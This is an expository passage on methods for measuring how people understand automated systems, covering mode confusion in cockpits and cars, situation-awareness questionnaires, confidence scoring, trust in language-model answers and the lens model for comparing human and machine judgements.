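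One group of drivers had an ordinary display of the car's modes. The other also had a coloured warning that grew as the automation approached its limits, along with sounds and signals through the steering wheel. Monsaingeon and colleagues measured where the drivers looked, how well they controlled the car after the automated steering stopped, and how well they understood the system. To measure understanding, the researchers had drivers rate statements about the system from 0 to 10, then scored the ratings so that 10 was completely correct.

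In sharp bends, the drivers with the extra warnings looked more at the instrument panel before the steering stopped. They also understood better that the automation could not handle every bend, scoring 6.2 on average against 4.3 for the other group. But they didn't keep closer to the centre of the lane after the steering stopped. In fog, they did keep closer to the centre, about 0.3 metres away on average against 0.4 for the other group, but they didn't look at the panel more or score significantly better on the statements about fog.

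Monsaingeon and colleagues suggest that drivers in fog noticed the size and colour of the warning at the edge of their vision and reacted without reading the message. The sound or the vibration in the wheel could have had the same effect. Either way, a researcher who judged the drivers' knowledge from their steering would have missed the improvement in bends and inferred an improvement in fog that the questionnaire did not show.

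The drivers were especially confused about the cruise control. On roads without lane markings, only the steering stopped, but drivers tended to agree with a statement that the cruise control became unavailable and then switched itself back on. After three weeks, the groups still averaged only 2.0 and 3.3 out of 10 on this statement. Its wording may have misled some drivers, because the steering did switch itself back on. But a driver who really believed the statement would still have taken the wheel, as would one who understood the system. The false belief would show only in how the driver used the pedals, whereas Monsaingeon and colleagues measured steering in this situation.

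### Understanding an AI writing assistant

No written rules specify what a language model should do next, so Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, planted errors that anyone could check. They asked 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants to write a job application letter with one. Participants could press a key to see up to five suggestions for how to continue, and the software put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five.

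Half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it worked, including how a language model produces likely continuations and how the software filters them. A short test confirmed that the second group knew more about how the assistant worked. Rismani and colleagues expected this group to guide the assistant more actively and write better letters.

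The groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in how much of the text they wrote themselves. But the group that knew more produced letters with more language errors per word, as counted by the checking program Grammarly. The difference was moderate, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. This group also accepted more of the faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and found the assistant easier to use. Two of the researchers rated the groups' letters about equally for relevance, flow and tone.

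Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system may have led people to trust it too much. They also consider that these participants may have paid more attention to the content of a suggestion than to its grammar. The longer video may have tired some of them. Native English speakers made up 67% of the group that watched the short video and 42% of the group that watched the longer one, although an analysis found no significant effect of native language on how many faulty suggestions people accepted.

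The result needs replicating, partly because the difference went in the opposite direction in an earlier trial with eight people. In that trial, 22% of the suggestions accepted by the group with the short video contained errors, compared with 11% for the other group. In the main experiment, the difference in this percentage wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.08). The difference in Grammarly's error count was significant, but it went against the researchers' prediction, so it is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as an established effect.

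The software recorded participants' requests and edits, but not why a mistake stayed in a letter. The participant might have missed it, thought it was correct, or meant to fix it and run out of time. In interviews, most participants said they had noticed errors in the suggestions. Some described fixing them or avoiding those suggestions, but nobody described leaving an error in. In the VNAV ALT case, too, the researchers knew what was wrong and could see who failed to correct it, but couldn't tell from that failure what each person had understood.

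The longer video might also have failed to help because it taught people about the assistant, while finding the mistakes required knowledge of English. Rismani and colleagues chose spelling and grammar mistakes because they are clear and easy to fix. Plausible false statements would be a harder test of oversight. Explaining how the system works might help more with those, since a person who knows that it produces likely continuations of text has a reason to check the facts.

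### Small groups who expect something to happen

The main advantage of all these experiments is that the researcher knows the machine's actual state. After an accident, investigators may have to reconstruct which mode was active and what the display showed. In the simulator, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens knew that the 747 was in VNAV ALT because they had put it there, and they could give all 20 pilots the same problem. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, as Landman did by staging the same stall with and without warning.

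But the samples are small, because airline pilots and full simulators are expensive. *Monitoring eye movements in real flight conditions* (2020) gives the small number of pilots in most eye-tracking experiments as one reason airlines and flying clubs don't yet use the method routinely in training. In the 747 study, four of the 20 pilots corrected the mode, which would be compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 44% if the pilots were a random sample. The study shows that experienced pilots can look at a mode label and fail to act on it, but gives only a rough idea of how often they do.

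Participants also know they are in an experiment. Chen and colleagues announced each series of numbers with a recorded message, and most of the unusual events came during one of these series. They added series with no event so that the pilots wouldn't learn to expect one. The drivers in Monsaingeon's experiment met 20 events in half an hour, after a tutorial that described all four situations in which the steering could stop. People who expect trouble probably check the displays more carefully than they would on an ordinary trip, but knowing that nobody will get hurt may make them less careful. It is therefore hard to say whether experiments overestimate or underestimate confusion in real use.

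Deception, as in Landman's experiment, makes an event less predictable, but it works best the first time. A pilot who has seen the aircraft stay level in VNAV ALT knows more about that mode, so researchers can't measure the original misunderstanding again in the same person. This makes it hard to collect the many observations that a small sample would need.

Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with actions, spoken comments and tests of knowledge. They suggest that the right control action may be the "gold standard", because a pilot who changes VNAV ALT to VNAV PTH in time has probably seen the label and understood it. They still advise checking what the pilot understood. This check is useful because some pilots might select the path mode before every descent out of habit. If the pilot does nothing, the researcher has to find out whether the pilot missed the label, misunderstood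 it or was thinking about something else. The most direct way is to pause the simulation and ask, but this interrupts the task.

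## Questions during the task and ratings of confidence

Asking operators which mode the controller is in gives more direct evidence of what they believe than eye movements or heart rate do. But operators may read the answer off the screen after hearing the question, and the answer alone doesn't show how sure they are.

### Three ways of asking

*Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)* (Endsley, 1988) introduced the best-known method. The researcher freezes a simulation at a moment the participant can't predict, hides the displays, and asks what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. At the tank, the questions might be "What is the oil level?", "Which mode is the controller in?" and "What will the valve do at 4.8 metres?" The simulation then continues. The researcher knows the true state of the simulation, so can mark each answer right or wrong.

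Questions during the task can distinguish between beliefs that body sensors can't. Suppose one operator thinks the controller is still in automatic mode, and another thinks that hold mode closes the valve at 4.8 metres. Both will be surprised at the same moment, but they will give different answers when asked about the mode.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the task running and the displays visible. Participants can put off a question until they have time for it, and the researcher records how long they take to answer and whether they are right. Operators get credit for knowing where to find information, which is reasonable because real operators have screens. But this is a serious weakness for measuring mode confusion, because an operator who had missed the HOLD label could hear the question, look at the label and answer correctly a second later.

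The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) asks participants to judge themselves, usually after the task. Salmon, in *Situation awareness measurement*, credits it to Taylor in 1990. In the short version, participants rate three things from 1 to 7: how well they understood the situation ($U$), how much attention it demanded ($D$), and how much attention they had to give ($S$). The score is

$$\mathrm{SART} = U - (D - S).$$

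Suppose an operator is sure that "hold" keeps the oil level steady and so sees nothing to worry about. Ratings of 6 for understanding, 2 for demand and 5 for supply give a score of 9. A second operator has read the label correctly and is busy working out whether the gauge has failed. Ratings of 4, 6 and 6 give a score of 4, so the mistaken operator appears to have more than twice as much situation awareness.

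This example is invented, but real data show a similar problem. In a meta-analysis published in 2020, Endsley compared self-ratings with people's answers to SAGAT and SPAM questions. Some studies found moderate correlations between SART and the answers, but most found no significant correlation. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect workload and people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. One study that supports this particularly well used QUASA, which records both whether answers are correct and how confident people are in them. People with higher SART scores tended to be more confident but less accurate.

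### Do the answers predict performance?

If these questions measure something that matters, people who answer them well should usually do the task better. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) reviewed 243 studies and found that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance equally well. SAGAT was more sensitive, meaning that it more often detected differences in awareness that the researchers had expected, for example between two display designs. Its sensitivity was 94% in the 64 studies that used it as intended and 85.5% across all 152 studies that tested its sensitivity, compared with 64% for SPAM.

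In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) objected to how Endsley calculated the results for performance. Endsley gave a paper full marks if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was statistically significant, and left all clearly non-significant results out of the average correlations.

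Most of the papers reported several correlations, which makes full marks easy to get. Suppose the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, the median in these papers. A single test then has a 41% chance of a significant result. With three tests, also the median, the chance of at least one significant result is

$$1 - (1 - 0.41)^3 \approx 0.79.$$

Bakdash and colleagues went back to 38 of the 46 papers and included all 241 correlations the papers reported. The average fell from 0.46 to 0.29, and 92% of the correlations were below Endsley's average. SPAM's average changed less than SAGAT's. Bakdash and colleagues didn't do a new search of the literature. To keep the comparison with Endsley fair, they kept some results from papers that had treated repeated measurements of one person as if they came from different people.

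The group's full meta-analysis, Bakdash (2021), covers ten measures of situation awareness, with 678 correlations from 77 papers. The average correlation with performance was 0.26, so differences in measured awareness account for about 7% (0.26 squared) of the differences in performance. Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings people with better awareness may perform slightly worse. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which combines 87 studies, describes the association with performance as moderate.

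The criticism of Endsley's averages is convincing, because a method that discards most of the weak results is unlikely to produce a weak average. But a low correlation with performance doesn't show that the questions fail to measure what people believe. A tank operator can know which mode is active and still be slow to find the shutdown button. Studies also tend to combine many questions into one score, and knowing the outside temperature probably doesn't affect how the operator handles the valve. A better test for research on conflict would be whether a single answer predicts the action that depends on it, such as whether the operator's answer about the mode predicts how soon they close the valve.

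Scoring answers only as right or wrong also hides whether the operator disagrees with the controller. Suppose foam on the oil is causing the high reading, and the controller has classified it as a sensor fault. An operator who answers "overfill" and one who answers "sensor fault" are both marked wrong, but only the first disagrees with the controller. To detect the conflict, the researcher has to keep the answers themselves and compare them with the controller's classification.

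### How a question changes what people attend to

Rouse and Morris suspected that measuring a mental model precisely tends to change it, and asking questions during a task is an obvious way to do so. After the first question about modes, the tank operator knows that the researcher cares about modes and will probably check the label more often. Freezing the simulation prevents the operator from looking up the answer, but not from preparing for the next question.

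Endsley found that SPAM affected performance or workload in six of the 15 studies that looked for such an effect, while none of 11 studies found one for SAGAT. Bakdash and colleagues object that this treats a nonsignificant result as proof of no effect. The samples were small enough that a study could easily miss a moderate effect. The studies also don't show whether the questions change what operators pay attention to, because an operator could start checking the mode label every minute without performing any differently.

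A researcher could use an eye tracker to measure how a question about the mode changes behaviour. Halfway through the session, the researcher would ask one group about the mode and another about the oil temperature. If the first group then looked at the mode label more often than the second, the question had changed the behaviour that the researcher wanted to study. The safest design is probably to ask each person about the mode only once, mixed in with unrelated questions, shortly after the controller has switched to hold. This yields only one useful answer per person, which is a serious drawback when the participants are airline pilots, who are hard to recruit.

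Freezing and hiding the displays also raises a concern about memory, since an operator may have known the level a moment ago and forgotten it. Endsley looked for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory and found no support for one. That is reassuring for ordinary facts such as speed or level, but it is less clear that it applies to a fleeting suspicion that the gauge looked odd, which the operator may drop before the freeze.

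The wording of a question can also give the operator hints. "Is the controller in hold?" suggests an answer, and "Which mode is the controller in?" still reminds the operator that there are several modes. "What is going on in the tank?" gives away the least, but people answer it in their own words, which the researcher must then interpret. It makes sense to ask this open question first. If the researcher then offers a list of explanations, the list needs a "something else" option. Otherwise, an operator who suspects foam will have to choose an explanation they don't believe if foam isn't listed.

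### Between confirmed correct and confidently wrong

Even a well-worded question doesn't measure how strongly the operator believes the answer. Confidence is central to Wen's account because Wen counts everything "between confirmed correct and convinced wrong" as interpretation conflict. The phrase is hard to apply because "convinced wrong" could describe an operator who is certain but mistaken, or one who is certain that the machine is wrong and may well be right.

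The phrase also puts truth and confidence on a single line, as if people became less correct as they became less sure. "Confirmed" adds a further condition, which is that somebody has checked. A grid keeps these apart. In this one, the controller is in hold and a researcher has asked the operator which mode is active:

| How sure the operator is | The operator answers "hold" | The operator answers "automatic" |
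|---|---|---|
| Certain after checking | Confirmed correct | Confidently wrong, perhaps after reading another tank's label |
| Certain without checking | Lucky correctness, perhaps from always assuming hold | Confidently wrong, perhaps after missing the change |
| Leaning towards the answer | Doubt about a correct answer | Doubt about a false answer |
| No idea | Lucky guess | Unlucky guess |

Partial understanding doesn't fit into a single cell because it involves more than one question. An operator who has checked that hold is active, but is certain that hold keeps the oil level steady, is confirmed correct about which mode is active and confidently wrong about what it does. Averaging the two answers would make the operator look half-informed and hide the important mistake about what hold does.

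If "convinced wrong" means certain and mistaken, then Wen's wording excludes confident error from the region of interpretation conflict. This is hard to defend, because Wen's own distance is greatest when the person and the machine give different interpretations with complete confidence. Confident error is also dangerous in practice, since an operator who is certain has no reason to look at the label again.

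More charitably, "convinced wrong" could describe someone whom the evidence has persuaded that their earlier interpretation was wrong. The conflict would then be settled at both ends of the region. Wen doesn't explain the phrase, so readers can't tell which meaning was intended.

Even an operator who is confirmed correct can be in severe conflict with the controller. This happens, for example, when the operator has lowered a measuring tape into the tank and found it nearly full, but the controller still classes the reading as a sensor fault. The grid describes only the operator, while a conflict depends on both parties. Neither the operator's confidence nor their correctness determines whether they agree with the controller. It therefore seems best to use the grid to describe the operator's understanding and to establish separately whether they disagree with the controller.

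### Scoring confidence

To place someone in the grid, a researcher can ask, "How likely is it that your answer is right?" A single reply shows little, because a person who says 70% should be wrong about 30% of the time. With many questions, the researcher can test calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right.

The Brier score combines confidence and correctness in one number. It is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities:

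$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $p_i$ is the stated probability that answer $i$ is right, and $o_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

Suppose three operators each answer ten questions about the controller's modes and get seven right. Anna always says 70%, Ben always says 100%, and Carla says 95% when she is right and 55% when she is wrong. Their scores are

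$$B_{\text{Anna}} = \frac{7(0.3)^2 + 3(0.7)^2}{10} = 0.21,$$

$$B_{\text{Ben}} = \frac{7(0)^2 + 3(1)^2}{10} = 0.30,$$

$$B_{\text{Carla}} = \frac{7(0.05)^2 + 3(0.55)^2}{10} \approx 0.09.$$

All three would get the same mark on an ordinary test. Carla has the best Brier score by far, but her average confidence is 83%, so she is more overconfident than Anna. She scores well because she can tell her right answers from her wrong ones.

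*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses two measures that separate these abilities. Expected calibration error groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 1 means perfect discrimination, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

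| Operator | Average confidence | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Carla | 83% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 1 |

Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help her decide which answers to check. Carla's confidence does help her, even though her ratings are too high. Carla's kind of confidence is more useful to a plant manager, who could check the screen whenever she feels less than sure.

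Ten questions are too few to measure calibration well. Seven right answers out of ten are compatible with a long-run accuracy anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A researcher could ask more questions, but then the operator would be thinking about modes for most of the session.

People also get the best expected Brier score by stating their actual confidence. If Ben believes that each answer has a 70% chance of being right, he can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and a worse score of 0.30 by saying 100%. Researchers can therefore pay participants according to the score without encouraging them to exaggerate. However, the score doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. An operator who mistakes hold for automatic gets the same score as one who mistakes it for manual with equal confidence, although only the first expects the valve to close by itself.

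The same approach can supply the numbers that Wen's distance needs. A researcher could freeze the tank at 4.5 metres and ask the operator to divide 100 points among "sensor fault", "overfill", "normal" and "something else". But few people have such numbers in mind, and an operator might give 80 points to an overfill one day and 60 the next without having changed their mind. A sensible researcher would ask in more than one way and report the range.

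### Misconception or ignorance

Teachers have long had a similar problem with multiple-choice tests, because a wrong answer can come from a misconception or from a lack of knowledge. In 1999, the physics educators Saleem Hasan, Diola Bagayoko and Ella Kelley proposed that students rate their certainty in each answer from 0, for a guess, to 5, for complete certainty. High certainty in a wrong answer suggests a misconception, while low certainty suggests a lack of knowledge. A right answer with low certainty may be a lucky guess.

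Tony Gardner-Medwin at University College London developed a marking scheme that rewards students for rating their certainty honestly. A student chooses level 1, 2 or 3 for each answer. A right answer earns that number of marks. A wrong one costs nothing at level 1, two marks at level 2 and six at level 3. If the student's probability of being right is $p$, the expected marks for the three levels are

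$$p, \qquad 2p - 2(1-p) = 4p - 2, \qquad 3p - 6(1-p) = 9p - 6.$$

Level 1 is the best choice when the chance of being right is below 67%, level 2 when it is between 67% and 80%, and level 3 when it is above 80%. Someone who always chooses level 3 and is right 60% of the time can expect to lose 0.6 marks per question.

The plant's next step depends on how confident operators are in their answers. If they guess when asked what hold does, a clear explanation may be enough. If they are certain that it keeps the level steady, they are unlikely to look for an explanation and may need to be shown the level rising in hold. Renaming the mode "valve frozen" might be even better.

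Some questionnaires hide this difference. In the driving study by Monsaingeon and colleagues, one group averaged 2.0 out of 10 on the statement about cruise control. A group can average 2 because everyone is fairly sure of the false statement, or because four-fifths are certain of it and the rest know it is false. The two cases call for different training, so researchers should report the spread of individual ratings as well as the average.

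Confidence ratings are hard to interpret because people use the scale differently and because asking "Are you sure?" can itself create doubt. People can also be certain of an answer but not of the reasoning behind it. For example, an operator can be sure that the controller is in hold but unsure why it went there.

### What people think a language model knows

Asking people what they are confident about is especially important when they work with AI. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* gives the example of surgeons, who may feel comfortable with a procedure, predict a low risk of complications, or accept a language model's recommendation. These are separate judgements, and a surgeon can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on another.

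Steyvers and colleagues showed participants questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the models had assigned, which the participants couldn't see. Wen's simulations lacked this comparison, in which a real person and a machine each assign a probability to the same statement. In an invented example in the paper, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.46 and the person gives it 0.95. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them would be about 0.16.

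The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. The 122 participants who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. They also tended to overestimate how often the models were right, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and a participant who expected the models' usual accuracy would have been too optimistic. The choice of questions explains the gap in AUC less easily, because the models and the participants were scored on the same answers.

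In a second experiment, with 179 participants, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. People were less confident when an explanation began with words such as "I am not sure", and more confident when it was longer. The extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for those that gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it.

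Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Most people lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they did change an answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model.

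People also assume that machines are surer of themselves than humans. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments in which participants watched an agent make choices and rated how confident it seemed. In the first, the agent had to find a faint striped pattern in one of two noisy images. The researchers generated the choices and response times in the same way whether they described the agent as a person or a robot, yet participants rated the robot as more confident. The difference was smaller when the task was to categorise emotions. Changing participants' beliefs about the agents' abilities changed the effect, which suggests that the effect comes largely from expectations about machines.

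This adds the person's estimate of the machine's assessment, which Wen's distance leaves out. The tank's classifier gave a sensor fault a probability of 0.7. An operator who assumes the classifier is certain might defer to it when they shouldn't, or dismiss it as hopelessly wrong when its output allowed for an overfill. A researcher would have to ask the operator both how likely a fault is and what probability they think the classifier gave it.

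A model's stated confidence isn't a perfect guide either. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* finds that models' confidence judgements are about as accurate as people's, but that models don't consistently update them after experience with a task. An engineer can print out a model's stated confidence, but still has to test whether it matches the model's accuracy.

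### How AI help changes self-assessment

Confidence in a model's answer can easily turn into confidence in oneself, because work done with AI is partly one's own. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT, which they had to consult at least once for each problem. On average, participants solved 12.98 problems but estimated that they had solved 16.50.

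People in an earlier study by other researchers averaged 9.45 on the same problems without AI, so AI probably did help. But that study tested different people at a different time, and Fernandes and colleagues did not test a group without AI. Their 2024 results therefore show that people overestimated how well they did with AI, but not that AI caused the overestimate.

Participants estimated, on average, that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.74 of the 20 problems, but it averaged 13.65 over 100 attempts. They overestimated ChatGPT's score by about four problems and their joint score with it by about three and a half. Judging by the spread of the answers, at least one participant must have entered a number above 20, but groups whose answers varied much less gave nearly the same average. Much of what looks like overconfidence in oneself may therefore be misplaced confidence in ChatGPT, which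 researchers would have missed if they had only asked participants how they themselves did.

Participants who knew more about the technical side of AI were more confident and judged their own performance less accurately. Similarly, in the experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who had learned more about a writing assistant left more errors in their letters. In both cases, the knowledge was about how AI works, which didn't necessarily help participants check a piece of logic or a sentence.

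Fernandes and colleagues also examined the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most. In the raw averages, the 110 people with the lowest scores overestimated by about 4.5 problems and the 22 with the highest by about 1.7. Chance alone can produce this pattern, because bad luck on the test can put someone in the lowest group without lowering their estimate. After modelling the data, Fernandes and colleagues concluded that the effect had disappeared with AI use.

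The published version of the research added a second experiment. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, half the participants used AI and half didn't, and the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessments. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports that the second experiment had 452 participants and that the Dunning–Kruger pattern was weaker or absent among those who had AI help. It argues that AI breaks the usual link between a person's work and their competence, since a novice can use it to produce work that looks like an expert's. People who judge their understanding by the quality of what they produce will then misjudge it.

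The clearest way to detect this is to test people without the AI. Fernandes and colleagues cite a study by Bastani and colleagues in which students did 48% better at mathematics with ChatGPT, but 17% worse than a control group in a later exam. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model didn't recognise such a decline in an unaided exam. In the terms of the grid, they were confidently wrong about their own ability, and their practice sessions had given them no reason to doubt it.

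*Designing Against Deskilling* found that feedback on how learners used AI led them to hand over less of their thinking to it. But learners can rely on AI less without knowing their own limits. To measure whether they know them, a researcher would have to ask students to predict their unaided scores before the exam and compare the predictions with the results.

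## Comparing many judgements by people and machines

Asking an operator about the controller's mode can prompt them to look at the mode label, so a researcher can't ask the question many times. A less intrusive method is to show the operator a long series of tank situations and ask for the same simple judgement each time. The researcher can then work out statistically which information the judgements depend on, without asking the operator to explain them.

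Psychologists have a standard framework for this, the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed from an analogy by his colleague Fritz Heider. As Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, people usually can't observe the thing they are judging, such as tomorrow's weather, and have to infer it from cues, such as today's temperature. The cues are like a lens between the person and the object, and each can mislead.

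Brunswik used the model to study vision. In 1955, Kenneth Hammond applied it to ten clinical psychologists, who each judged the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. Hammond also had the patients' scores on a standard IQ test, so he could compare how much each feature influenced a clinician with how strongly it was related to measured IQ. The median correlation between the clinicians' judgements and the test scores was 0.47.

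### Estimating what each judge relies on

Suppose a researcher prepares 100 tank situations, each with its own values for a few cues, such as the gauge level and the gap between the rate of rise and what the pump can deliver. The operator and the classifier both rate how likely an overfill is in each situation. For each of them, a linear regression finds the weights $b$ that best reproduce the ratings:

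$$\hat{Y} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots$$

Here each $x$ is a cue, $\hat{Y}$ is the rating the weights predict, and the residual is the actual rating $Y$ minus $\hat{Y}$. The weights are close to what Wen calls $f_1$, the step from an observation to an interpretation. If the operator and the classifier have very different weights, the same readings lead them to different conclusions.

The lens model equation shows how far such a difference explains their disagreement. For two judges, it is

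$$r = G\,R_1R_2 + C\sqrt{1-R_1^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_2^2}.$$

The agreement $r$ is the correlation between the two judges' actual ratings. $R_1$ is the correlation between the first judge's ratings and the ratings predicted from that judge's own weights, and $R_2$ is the same for the second judge. A value of 1 for either means that the weights reproduce that judge's ratings perfectly. $G$ is the correlation between the two sets of predicted ratings, so it measures how similar the two weightings are in practice. $C$ is the correlation between the two sets of residuals, so it measures agreement that the weights don't explain, for instance because both judges noticed something that the researcher left off the list of cues.

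*A LAMSTAR Network-Based Human Judgment Analysis* (Yoon, He and Bolton) gives the equation with the true value in place of the second judge. *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory* (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021) applies the equation to two people but leaves out the term with $C$, which is usually small.

The equation follows from splitting every rating into a predicted part and a residual. Regression makes the residuals uncorrelated with the cues, so one judge's residuals are also uncorrelated with the other judge's predicted ratings. The two judges' ratings can therefore correlate only through their predicted parts or through their residuals. If each judge's ratings are scaled to a variance of 1, the predicted part has a standard deviation of $R$ and the residual one of $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, which gives the equation's two terms. This derivation requires both regressions to use the same cues.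 Stewart's *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* extends the equation to judges with different cues, such as an operator who can hear the pump and a classifier that has no microphone.

### Two ways to reach the same agreement

Suppose the operator's and the classifier's judgements correlate at $r = 0.7$. They might use identical weights, which the classifier applies perfectly and the operator applies inconsistently, rating the same situation 40 one time and 70 another. Then $G = 1$, $R_1 = 1$ and $R_2 = 0.7$.

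Alternatively, both might apply their weights perfectly, but the weights differ. Let the two cues vary independently and have the same scale. The operator considers only the level, with weights of 1 and 0. The classifier gives the level a weight of 0.7 and the gap a weight of −0.71, because a rise that the pump can't explain suggests a faulty gauge. Both sets of predicted ratings then have a variance of about 1, and their correlation is

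$$G = (1)(0.7) + (0)(-0.71) = 0.7.$$

| What lies behind the agreement | $G$ | $R_1$ (classifier) | $R_2$ (operator) | $C$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, inconsistent operator | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | no effect | 0.7 |
| Different weights, both consistent | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | no effect | 0.7 |
| Slightly different weights, inconsistent operator | 0.875 | 1 | 0.8 | no effect | 0.7 |
| Different weights, both use an unlisted cue | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.7 |

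Only a difference in weights is a difference of interpretation. An inconsistent operator may still disagree with the classifier at a given moment and act on it, but the disagreement does not consistently go in one direction, and explaining the classifier's reasoning would not remove it.

People's judgements are often inconsistent enough to lower agreement noticeably. Doherty and colleagues describe a study in which 16 managers at an insurance company judged job applicants from 200 case files with 66 cues each. When the researchers tested each manager's weights on new cases, $R$ ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. If two managers at the top of that range had identical weights and unrelated residuals, their judgements would correlate at only $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. Someone who saw only this correlation might conclude that the two managers had quite different ideas about whom to hire.

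Averaging the managers' judgements raised $R$ to 0.74 because some of their inconsistencies cancelled out. It also blended their weights, so the average is a poor guide to what any one manager thought mattered.

Doherty and colleagues were responding to *Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who define noise as unwanted variability in judgements. The book counts a judge's stable, personal way of weighing the evidence as one kind of noise. Doherty and colleagues object that such differences often reflect training, values and experience, and can be grounds for honest disagreement. Research on interpretation conflict needs to separate these differences from random error, because an operator who always discounts a certain gauge after years of trouble with it may know something that the classifier's designers didn't.

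### Whether the weights describe what people think

In one study, most of the people tested recognised the weights that a regression had produced from their own judgements, though an operator might not. Forty accounting students each rated 160 imaginary job offers that differed in 19 respects. The researchers calculated each student's weights and later asked 11 of the students to pick out their own set from all 40. Seven chose correctly, which would happen by chance about twice in a billion tries.

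This is better self-knowledge than Nisbett and Wilson's work would suggest, and better than people show when they state their weights themselves. In a study of university salaries, 40 volunteers described how much weight they gave to each of 28 facts about a colleague. For all 40, the weights from regression predicted their decisions about new cases better than their own descriptions did. Doherty and colleagues compare this to people's knowledge of their own faces, which they can pick out from a set of photographs but can't describe well in words and numbers. A researcher could do the same at the tank by showing the operator several weightings and asking which one looks familiar.

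People are also poor at guessing one another's weights. After a bitter three-month strike at Dow Chemical in 1971, three negotiators from each side took part in a re-enactment. They rated 25 possible contracts that varied in length, pay rise, the use of operators and the number of strikers the company would take back. Each also estimated a counterpart's weights. These estimates were poor, although the negotiators had known one another for years and were confident that they understood their counterparts.

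Berndt Brehmer, who studied such conflicts in the 1970s, argued that inconsistency makes this worse. If someone's judgements follow no clear pattern, the other party can't attribute them to a different policy and tends to suspect incompetence or a hidden motive.

A judge can be consistent and still have a low $R$. An operator might follow a strict rule that a weighted sum can't represent, such as worrying about a high level only when the pump is running. Or the operator might respond consistently to foam, which isn't on the list of cues. In both cases, the regression leaves part of the operator's interpretation in the residuals, where the researcher may mistake it for noise. Repeating some situations helps distinguish the two, because an operator who follows a rule the regression missed will give the same rating twice. The salary study included 25 repeats among its 175 profiles for this purpose.

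Yoon and colleagues replaced the regression with a type of neural network that can represent more complicated rules while still indicating which groups of cues matter. Six students each estimated the chance that two aircraft would come too close in 45 trials. The network captured the students' judgements better than the regression did, while the regression was better suited to the true probabilities. This is consistent with the idea that people combine cues in ways that a weighted sum misses. But a flexible model can also fit accidental patterns in 45 judgements, so the result would be more convincing if the network predicted new judgements by the same students.

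The equation also ignores differences in averages. If the operator rated every situation 20 points higher than the classifier, their correlation would be 1, even though the operator would press the shutdown button more often. A researcher therefore has to compare the average ratings separately.

Researchers have long used this method despite these problems. Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* combined results from 259 tasks in 78 papers and found that people's judgements were, on average, fairly accurate.

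### Pilots and collision alerts

The lens model can include more than two judges, and some of them can be computer programs. Bisantz and Pritchett (2003), in *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms*, used this version to compare people's judgements about aircraft collisions with algorithms that a future warning system might use. They reanalysed an experiment that researchers had already examined with analysis of variance, which compares averages between conditions. They found the same main effects, but also learned more about what information people relied on and how the displays changed this. People's judgements resembled the algorithms' in some respects but not in others.

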